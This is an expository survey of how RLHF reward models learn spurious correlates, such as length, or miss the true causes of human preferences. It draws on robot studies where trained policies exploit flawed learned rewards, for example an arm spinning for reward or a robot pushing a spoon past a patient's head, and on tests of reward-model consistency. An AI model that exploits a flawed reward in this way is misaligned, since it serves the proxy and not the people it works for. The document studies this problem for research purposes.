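# Reward models that miss what drives human preferences, and the effect on models trained with them

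## Reward models and the features behind human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and remains a standard part of training conversational AI systems.

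A reward model stands in for human judgement, but it can predict people's choices without tracking the reasons for them. Length is the usual example. Suppose people choose answers because they are correct, and correct answers also tend to be long. A reward model can then predict most of the choices from length alone. If it does, its score will rise when an answer gets longer and hardly change when the answer becomes wrong. Training pushes the language model towards whatever raises the score, so it learns to favour length over correctness.

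### From comparisons to a trained model

The pipeline starts from a language model that developers have trained to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate good examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. As of late 2026, post-training also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether a solution is right. RLHF covers style and subtler preferences that are hard to put into a rule.

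The first step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. To train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a very good reward model will fail to predict many individual labels. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers write their own messages to a model and pick one of two replies at each turn of the conversation (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

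Next, developers fit the reward model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, they normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

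loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding an amount determined by the prompt alone, such as ten points for every answer to a medical question, therefore doesn't change any predicted preference.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this step. The policy π therefore maximises

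average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ∥ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's, and beta (β) sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also guards against overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

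This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a popular training method:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by beta. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

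π(A | x) / π(B | x) = (π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)) × exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

Under this formula, if two answers get equal scores, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however much they differ in quality. If the scores differ, a small beta greatly magnifies the difference. Real training runs only approximate the optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which a reward pushes the policy. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. It does this by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so a policy trained this way contains an implicit reward, which can have the same faults.

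Two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. For example, multiplying every score by ten leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta, the KL penalty coefficient, by ten.

### Causal features, spurious features and sensitivity

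A feature of an answer is causal if changing it alone changes people's preferences. A spurious feature is correlated with preferred answers in the data, but changing it alone doesn't affect people's preferences.

The corresponding quantity for the reward model is sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. For an answer y, the counterfactual answer y′ is a rewrite in which, as far as possible, only that feature differs. The sensitivity at y is r(x, y′) − r(x, y). The rewrite often changes other features too, because few properties of a text can change alone. For example, making an answer more complete usually makes it longer.

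Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measure how a feature affects human preferences by adapting a measure from earlier work on causal inference with text. The measure is how often people would choose an answer with the feature over one that lacks it but is otherwise identical, averaged over all the settings of the other features. One half means the feature has no effect on average. A feature can matter on every prompt and still score one half, because opposite effects can cancel out. For example, people may want a summary to be terser than a short story, so the same cut can improve one answer and spoil another.

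Lamparth and colleagues use a definition that involves no rewriting. They call a feature spurious if, across the answers used for testing, the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They treat this as a conservative substitute for the causal definition, since preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causes. Length often counts as relevant under their definition because it carries some information about quality.

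The interventional definitions distinguish two errors. A reward model misses a cause when changing a feature changes people's preference but not the score. It relies on a correlate when the change affects only the score. Much of the literature concentrates on the second error. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, requires that the reward stay the same when only a non-causal factor such as length changes. This requirement is sensible, but a reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet it while missing every cause. Remedies can be grouped by the error they address. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes from methods that strengthen the influence of causal ones.

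Missing a cause of human preferences and rewarding its correlates tend to lead to each other. When a reward model has no usable representation of a cause, the labels still reflect that cause, and training attributes its influence to correlated features that the model does represent. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Relying on a correlate can also keep the model from learning the cause. Once the correlate has given the preferred answer a lead of 3 points, the loss pushes the two scores apart less than a tenth as strongly as it would if they were equal, so the model learns little about the cause from pairs that the correlate already explains.

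Identifying what causes a preference doesn't show whether those causes are good ones. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They found that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Plausibly, the workers chose these replies because they contained a link, regardless of whether it worked. If so, a reward model that favours dead links has learned the cause of the preference correctly, and the fault lies in the preference. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Better modelling helps when a reward model predicts people's choices wrongly, but when it accurately predicts poor choices, the remedy is better-informed judges.

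### A reward that responds only to length

This example applies the optimum formula to a reward model that misses a cause of human preferences. Suppose each prompt has four possible answers, one for each combination of correct or wrong and short or long. People care only about correctness. In the reference policy's answers, correct ones are mostly long and wrong ones mostly short. The reward model gives 1 to any long answer and 0 to any short one, so its sensitivity to length is 1 and its sensitivity to correctness is 0. The table shows the policy before training and at the optimum with beta at 0.2, for these prompts and for a second set where the correlation between correctness and length is reversed.

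| Answer | Reward | Usual prompts, before | Usual prompts, after | Reversed prompts, before | Reversed prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Correct, long | 1 | 40% | 79.5% | 10% | 19.9% |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 40% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, long | 1 | 10% | 19.9% | 40% | 79.5% |
| All correct answers | | 50% | 79.6% | 50% | 20.4% |

This reward model looks respectable on the standard test, with an accuracy of 80%. The test compares one correct and one wrong answer, both drawn from the reference policy on the usual prompts. In 64% of pairs, the correct answer is long and the wrong one is short, and the reward model ranks them correctly. In 4%, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, and the reward model ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 32%, the answers are the same length and their scores tie, which counts as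 half correct.

Training on this reward helps up to a point. With beta at 0.2, the probability of each long answer relative to each short one rises by a factor of e^5, about 148, and the share of correct answers rises from 50% to about 80%. Lowering beta further can't raise the share past 80%, because it only removes the last short answers, and training doesn't change the four-to-one ratio of correct to wrong answers among the long ones. A reward of 1 for correctness, with the same beta, would have raised the share above 99%.

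On the reversed prompts, where long answers are mostly wrong, training with the same reward model lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to about 20%. An evaluation that used only the usual prompts would have shown a clear improvement.

A simple example shows how fitting could produce such a reward. Suppose people always choose the correct answer and toss a coin when both are right or both wrong. Suppose also that long answers are correct more often, so that people pick the long answer over the short one 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with length as its only input would then score long answers log 4 (about 1.39) higher than short ones, even though the labelers don't care about length.

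A reward model can also be only partly insensitive to a feature. With beta unchanged, adding a bonus of 0.1 for correctness to the length reward raises the share of correct answers to about 87% on the usual prompts and 30% on the reversed ones. But training still makes the policy worse on the reversed prompts.

### Why preference pairs may not reveal the causes

If both features are visible to the reward model in the example and the data are plentiful, it could learn from pairs of equal length that people pick the correct answer, and from pairs of equal correctness that length doesn't affect their choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examine the conditions under which real preference data would work like this. They treat a prompt with its two answers as the treatment, like a drug in a medical study, and the person's choice as the outcome. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation*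 (2026) uses much the same mapping, with the prompt as context or as a possible confounder.

Three assumptions then allow a causal reading of the observed choices. Consistency means that the recorded label is the choice the person would make if shown that pair. Unconfoundedness means that no hidden trait of the person judging influences both which pair they see and what they prefer. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

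The positivity assumption is unrealistic for free text, because almost none of the possible answers ever appear in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency says that a set of underlying features captures everything in a text that affects the reward. Latent positivity says that every combination of those features can occur. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the average choice among pairs with the same features can be used to predict what people would choose on a new pair with those features. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough, for instance when data come from several environments. The reward model must also learn the features itself, because nobody can label every answer for everything that might matter.

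Latent positivity is harder to satisfy when features are correlated. For example, complete answers are seldom succinct, and questions about work mostly get formal replies. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, with correlations between the two features ranging from 0 to 0.9, and tested them on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

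| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same kind of pairs | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy barely changes on the ordinary test but drops by almost seven points on conflicting pairs. Some of the gap between the two columns exists even at zero correlation, probably because opposing features leave smaller differences in true reward, so the drop down the right-hand column is better evidence of the problem. Both features are real causes in this experiment, so the reward models are misjudging the relative weight of two causes, which is a milder fault than relying on a spurious one. The setting is realistic in one respect, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

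The reason is mostly that the training data has too few pairs in which the two features favour different answers. When both features favour the same answer, any positive weights give the right ranking, so only conflicting pairs provide evidence about which feature mattered. For normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half of all pairs at zero correlation and about 14% at 0.9. In principle, more data would solve this unless the features were perfectly correlated, in which case no pairs would conflict.

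Differences between people cause a separate problem, which more data may not fix. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is absent from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, it is worth 1.2 units on average. But four in five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model gives lower scores to responses that include it.

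Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting, with pairs chosen at random, ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives on average. This voting rule, the Borda count, takes little account of how much a minority has at stake. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They found the effect in real reward models, which they trained on Bai and colleagues' separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using each set alone and both together. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies, the reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness alone 4%, and the one trained on both 25%.

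The problem is worse when the people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do. A reward model fitted to their choices could learn to favour jargon for everyone who asks such questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding on an extended version of the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, which added synthetic labels for each prompt under the other objective. They gave the reward model each judge's objective and varied how often that objective matched the type of prompt.

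When the judge's objective was unrelated to the type of prompt in the training data, a simple reward model was right on 60% of mismatched cases, such as a judge focused on helpfulness assessing a prompt written to provoke harm. When the two always matched, as in the original data, it was right on 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A more elaborate design, which discouraged the model from encoding the judge's objective in its representation of the text, reached 59% when the two matched nine times in ten, against 56% for the simple model. When they always matched, the elaborate design lost this advantage and scored 53.5%. It could make better use of a few mismatched pairs in the training data, but could not make up for having none.

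Reward models can also fail on text unlike anything in their training comparisons, whether a policy or a person wrote it. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness-only reward models predicted human choices very well on pairs like those in training. They then tested the models on two human-written replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One reply admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The reward models strongly preferred the other, which was fluent and claimed to quote a government site but got the number of electors wrong. This may be because their training data contained only model-written text, though crowdworkers who did not check facts might have made the same choice.

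Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that people must change how they gather comparisons. They recommend asking judges for their reasons and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one chosen feature, so that only this feature can explain a preference between them. Generating such pairs requires a language model that can change one feature of a text without changing the others.

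## Simulated robots: a reward learned without one of its causes

In simulated robot tasks, the designers supply the true reward as a formula, so researchers can measure exactly how far a reward model departs from it. They can't do this for human preferences, because nobody can write down the true reward behind them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used these formulas to label preference pairs, trained reward models on the labels alone, and then graded the resulting policies with the same formulas.

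A robot policy chooses movements instead of words, so each preference pair consists of two trajectories, which are recordings of states and actions. The reward model scores every step, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the two trajectories' total scores.

### Accurate rankings and poor policies

The study's main comparison covers four tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target, and the true reward is lower the farther the tip is from the target and the more force the motors use. In Feeding, a robot arm carries a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. The robot gains reward when food reaches the mouth and loses reward for spills and rough contact. Itch Scratching requires repeatedly rubbing one spot on a person's arm, and Lunar Lander is a spacecraft landing game.

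The reward model's input includes both causes of the true reward and distractors. In Reacher, the input consists of 13 numbers. The formula for the true reward uses five of them: the offset between the fingertip and the target, and the two motor torques. The other eight, such as the joint speeds, are distractors.

To generate preference pairs, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then ran it with random actions mixed in at six rates from 0% to 100%, which gave trajectories ranging from skilled to useless. They labelled every possible pair using the true reward, so the labels contained no errors. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table gives the results for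 the largest set.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | True reward, policy trained on learned reward | True reward, policy trained on true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −747.1 | 178.6 | no measure | no measure |

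The policies trained on the learned reward were poor mainly because the reward model wrongly scored their behaviour above good behaviour, not because reinforcement learning was too weak. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. The order was the same in the other three tasks.

The result was different in a fifth task, Half Cheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs. The learned reward scored the two policies about equally when trained on 7,140 pairs, but it scored the better one much higher when trained on 52,326. A single cause that is among the inputs seems much easier to learn than a combination of several.

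### Irrelevant inputs, hidden causes and causes that are hard to compute

Tien and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant inputs in two ways. In one experiment, they gave a linear reward model only hand-picked features that corresponded to the true reward. Policies trained on it succeeded 99.7% of the time in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching. Adding the raw observations back made the policies worse, even though the reward model then had strictly more information. In the other experiment, they started from the full input and deleted the distractors, which generally helped. The problem was hard to detect from accuracy on held-out pairs, which was above 92% in every task with the distractors present.

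Deleting distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main fault involved a real cause. In the training data, moving the spoon in a certain direction usually brought it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward that movement almost regardless of where the spoon was. A correct reward for the movement would change sign once the spoon passed the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising, so the robot pushed the spoon into and past the patient's head.

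Next, the researchers removed the information about the food, one of the causes of the true reward, from the reward model's input in Feeding. The policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4% and its true reward from 126 to −121. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Without the food information, the reward model had shown the omitted-variable bias described earlier, putting extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and on one of the robot's joint angles, which has no bearing on the true reward.

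The reward model needed the hidden information to tell good feeding from bad, but a policy didn't need it to act well. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same information missing, still succeeded 99% of the time. With everything visible, Feeding succeeded 97% of the time in this comparison but 60% in the main one. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a fall to 4% is large from either starting point.

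Itch Scratching shows that a cause can be present in the input and still have no effect on the score. Scratching means touching the right spot, some distance from the previous contact, without pressing too hard. The reward model received all the positions and forces needed to detect a scratch, but failed to do so even with perfect labels, more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that simple correlations among a few variables, which hold throughout a trajectory, kept the network from learning a relation among many variables that matters only at certain moments.

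### More data, larger networks and noisy labels

More training data raised the reward models' accuracy in all four tasks but did not reliably improve the policies. In Reacher, increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The Feeding policy did improve, with success rising from 6% to 60%. In Itch Scratching, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.8%, but success rose only from 0% to 1%.

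Larger networks gave mixed results too. Policy performance improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset. On the smallest datasets, larger networks did worse, and here accuracy on held-out pairs mostly agreed with the policy results. Tien and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent for choosing a policy. A network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than the standard network on the reward model's training data (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60).

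With noisy labels, held-out accuracy was misleading. One simulated judge sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities and mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on its labels were at least as accurate on held-out pairs as those trained on perfect labels, but they led to far worse policies. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

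A hidden cause was easier to detect with the EPIC measure. Hiding the food information raised the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards from 0.17 to 0.68 on the training data, before any policy had trained on the learned reward. This check requires the true reward, so it isn't available for human preferences.

### How the policy leaves the training data

In Reacher, the trained arm spins instead of reaching for the target. In the training trajectories, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher true reward, and the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly affects accuracy on held-out pairs, because those trajectories come from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training data. Speeds in that mixture vary only moderately, and most comparisons depend on other features.

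Reinforcement learning then searches for behavior that raises the learned reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this reward per step is 0.01 times the speed minus the distance to the target. If speeds in the training data differ by at most 10 units, speed can shift a comparison by at most 0.1 per step. An arm that spins at 200 units gets 2 per step from speed, more than it could lose from any distance to the target. No preference pair included an arm spinning that fast, so no label penalized it. Each increase in speed raises the reward and takes the policy further from the data. In the actual experiment, the learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for the good one.

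Tien and colleagues measured this drift with a classifier trained to distinguish the reward model's training data from the states and actions of the new policy. They used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two. Hiding the food information in Feeding raised the estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. Label noise raised it from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors present, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

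In an appendix, the researchers tried to penalise the drift by subtracting the classifier's estimate from the learned reward, with weights from 0.01 to 10. No weight helped, and performance became even worse than without the penalty. They attribute this to the classifier staying fixed while the policy trained, which gave the policy a second learned function to exploit.

They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled comparisons among them and with the old data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. This is discouraging because new comparisons should in principle penalise a spinning arm as soon as it appears, although ten trajectories per round is a modest number.

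### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. Size and colour explain the choices equally well, but a short reason, such as "it picks up the large box", shows that the person is choosing by size.

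Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. A fixed language model converts the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector s. A trainable network converts the trajectory into a vector v, and the score is the inner product v · t. The method splits v into a part along the reason and a remainder:

v_reason = ((v · s) / (s · s)) s, and v_rest = v − v_reason

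The score splits in the same way, into v_reason · t and v_rest · t. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the first part alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. In the strict version, another term penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the second part. A looser version only pushes the difference in the first part to be larger than the difference in the second. A further term limits the first part's share of the total score, to stop the second from shrinking to nothing. Once trained, the reward model needs only the trajectory and the task description.

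Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The test swapped the colours. Each task had 1,000 preference pairs.

| Reward model | Pick, usual colours | Pick, swapped colours | Place, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
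| Choices only, one task | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Choices only, both tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 94.0% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 99.3% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 96.7% | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Adding reasons to the training signal barely helped on its own. The gain came largely from limiting what other features could explain. When Hwang and colleagues removed that limit, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%. With camera images as input, strict ReCouPLe was right 71% of the time after the swap. The model trained only on choices from the Pick task was right 17% of the time, so it was mostly following colour.

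Adding reasons helped more than adding choices. On Pick with swapped colours, the model trained on both tasks' choices rose from 57% with 200 pairs per task to 69% with 2,000. Strict ReCouPLe scored 73% with 200 pairs per task and 91% with 2,000. It reached 78% with the usual 1,000 pairs and reasons for only a quarter of them.

These tests favoured the method because a program wrote the reasons and the stated reason was always the true one. A second set of tasks used more varied reasons, sampled according to how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred trajectory. With these reasons, the two versions of ReCouPLe reached 66% and 63% on a task absent from training, compared with 55% for learning from choices alone.

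Hwang and colleagues report in an appendix that the success of the resulting policies rose with accuracy on this unfamiliar task, with a correlation of 0.92. Tien and colleagues found no reliable link when the test pairs came from the same source as the training data. Accuracy on shifted data may therefore be a better guide to how well a policy will perform. However, the correlation covers only four training methods, and the policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, which gave them less opportunity to learn extreme behaviour like the spinning arm.

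### Asking about neglected features

Reasons help with features that people mention, but two further studies address features that people neglect while teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person guides a robot arm through a task several times, and the robot infers a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Someone teaching the arm to carry a coffee cup might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. Standard methods treat this inconsistency as a sign that the distance to the laptop doesn't matter.

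The proposed method has the robot ask about features that vary widely across demonstrations. It compares each feature's variation across the demonstrations with its variation in simulations where the feature did or did not matter. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then states which feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations. In the final fit, the new demonstrations count strongly for the neglected feature and weakly for the others, and the weighting is reversed for the original demonstrations.

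In simulation this recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. The evidence from people is weaker. Twelve participants taught a real robot arm with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation naming the neglected feature. The reward changed by −0.018 with no guidance, −0.016 after watching and +0.021 after the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories. Without the special weighting, the change after the explanation was also negative, at −0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the benefit depended heavily on knowing which feature each person had attended to.

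The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with preference pairs. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative, usually one that differs in a neglected feature. In simulation, this improved the true reward by 13.0% over standard question selection after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

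In a study with another twelve people, the revised starting estimates and an explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The experimenters supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the detection step. If the explanations lead people to judge only the neglected feature, their answers don't show how to weigh it against the others. In simulations of these explanations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse. One participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

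### What applies to language models

Reward models for text also learn from comparisons in which features are correlated, so the robot results give good reason to doubt that high accuracy on held-out pairs shows a reward is safe to train on. Asking for reasons could also work for text, since the people who compare answers can explain their choices in words.

Detecting a missing cause would be much harder for text. Tien and colleagues could classify each of the 40 numbers in the Feeding input as a cause or a distractor, and the methods for finding neglected features also start with a short list of candidates. No such list exists for everything that might matter in an answer, and there is no true reward to compare against to find out that something is missing. But reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, which already represents many complex features. The robot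 reward models may have failed to work out "scratched" from positions and forces partly because they were small networks without pretraining.

Another difference is that the robot policies started untrained and could reach states unlike anything in the preference data, whereas a language model can already write competently when RLHF begins. The usual KL penalty in RLHF also compares the model's probabilities directly with those of the reference policy, so there is no separate classifier to exploit. The failed penalty in the robot study is therefore weak evidence against the one used in RLHF. But the KL penalty cannot correct the reward model's errors on answers that the reference policy already gives, such as the long, wrong answers in the earlier example.

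## Reward models that make little use of the question

People's preferences obviously depend on whether an answer fits the question. Clear instructions for baking bread don't help someone who asked how to mend a bicycle. Fit is also easier to test than most features of a text, because researchers can take two questions that each have a good answer and swap the answers. This changes how well each answer matches its question but keeps its wording, length and style the same.

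Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, and their reward models scored close to chance. Newer reward models do much better when the question and answer are obviously mismatched, but make more mistakes when the mismatch is subtle.

### Similar questions with different answers

The test, called Contrast Instructions, consists of pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Both answers are short and fluent, so a judge can only tell which is right by noticing whether the question says "subtractive" or "additive".

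Shen and colleagues assembled the pairs automatically from four datasets in which people had ranked the answers. The datasets cover Stack Exchange questions, translation, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They used a sentence-embedding model to turn each prompt into a vector, and kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The upper limit is meant to exclude prompts that mean the same thing.

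They then measured two things, with A and B standing for the two prompts of a pair and their answers:

- Response consistency is the share of cases where r(prompt A, answer A) > r(prompt A, answer B).
- Instruction consistency is the share of cases where r(prompt A, answer A) > r(prompt B, answer A).

Each reward model was a version of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, trained on one dataset with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares the models' results with their accuracy on ordinary held-out preference pairs.

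| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | People's response consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 67.3% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 81.0% |
| Translation | 78.0% | 56.4% | 48.4% | 89.0% |
| Paraphrase | 85.0% | 60.1% | 48.5% | 83.0% |
| Summaries | 72.1% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 78.0% |
| Average | 75.6% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 82.8% |

Chance is 50% on both measures, and people averaged 81.7% on instruction consistency. Training a single reward model on all four datasets didn't help. That model scored 53.0% and 48.8%.

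The human baseline is rough because it comes from a majority vote among three of the paper's own authors on 100 randomly chosen items. Other people might do worse, but a gap of about 30 points is too large to come from a rough baseline alone. The majority vote was also wrong on nearly a fifth of the items, probably because some answers suit both prompts. For example, in one pair of tweets, both paraphrases report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked.

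The result for summaries is the most surprising. In one pair of articles, one is about a woman left homeless by a storm and the other is about a couple who had almost given up hope of having a child. A reader could easily match the summaries to those articles, yet the reward model for this dataset did slightly worse than chance.

### What a score near chance means

A score near 50% doesn't prove that a reward model ignores the question. Any reward can be written as a sum of three parts:

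r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y)

Here a(x) is the general level of scores for prompt x, b(y) is the appeal of answer y regardless of the prompt, and m(x, y) is the part of the score that depends on the combination of prompt and answer.

Response consistency compares two answers to the same prompt, so a(x), which depends only on the prompt, cancels, but b(y), which depends only on the answer, does not. Suppose an answer gets one point for fitting the prompt, and answer B gets two points more than answer A regardless of fit. The reward model then scores answer B higher for both prompts and is right half the time, even though its scores reflect fit. The 53.6% accuracy therefore shows that fit affected the scores little compared with the general appeal of the answers.

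Instruction consistency compares one answer's scores under two prompts, so b(y) cancels and a(x) remains. Since Bradley–Terry training leaves a(x) unconstrained, large differences in it can push a reward model's instruction consistency towards 50% even if the model judges well how answers fit prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models choose training data across prompts, found that these differences are large. In six reward models, 34% to 64% of the variance in scores was between prompts, although human ratings on the same dataset showed practically none.

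A reward model that completely ignored the prompt would give answer A the same score under both prompts and fail every instruction comparison, because passing requires a strictly higher score. The 49.4% result means the scores changed with the prompt, but in the right direction only about half the time.

Response consistency matters more for training a policy, because a(x) does not affect the optimal policy. When response consistency is low, a fluent answer to a slightly different question may score as well as the right one.

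### Why ordinary accuracy hides the problem

In ordinary preference data, both answers in a pair were written for the same prompt, so one is seldom worse because it answers a different question. The training labels therefore provide little information about whether an answer fits its prompt, and a held-out set from the same source hardly tests this. The latent positivity assumption described earlier fails here because good answers to the wrong question almost never appear in the data.

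Shen and colleagues confirmed this by adding such pairs to reward model training, using contrast-format examples from the training portions of the four datasets. Average response consistency rose from 53.6% to 64.2% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 62.9%, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. LLaMA-7B could evidently use the prompt more than it did after standard training. It still fell far short of people, even though the new training examples had the same format as the test.

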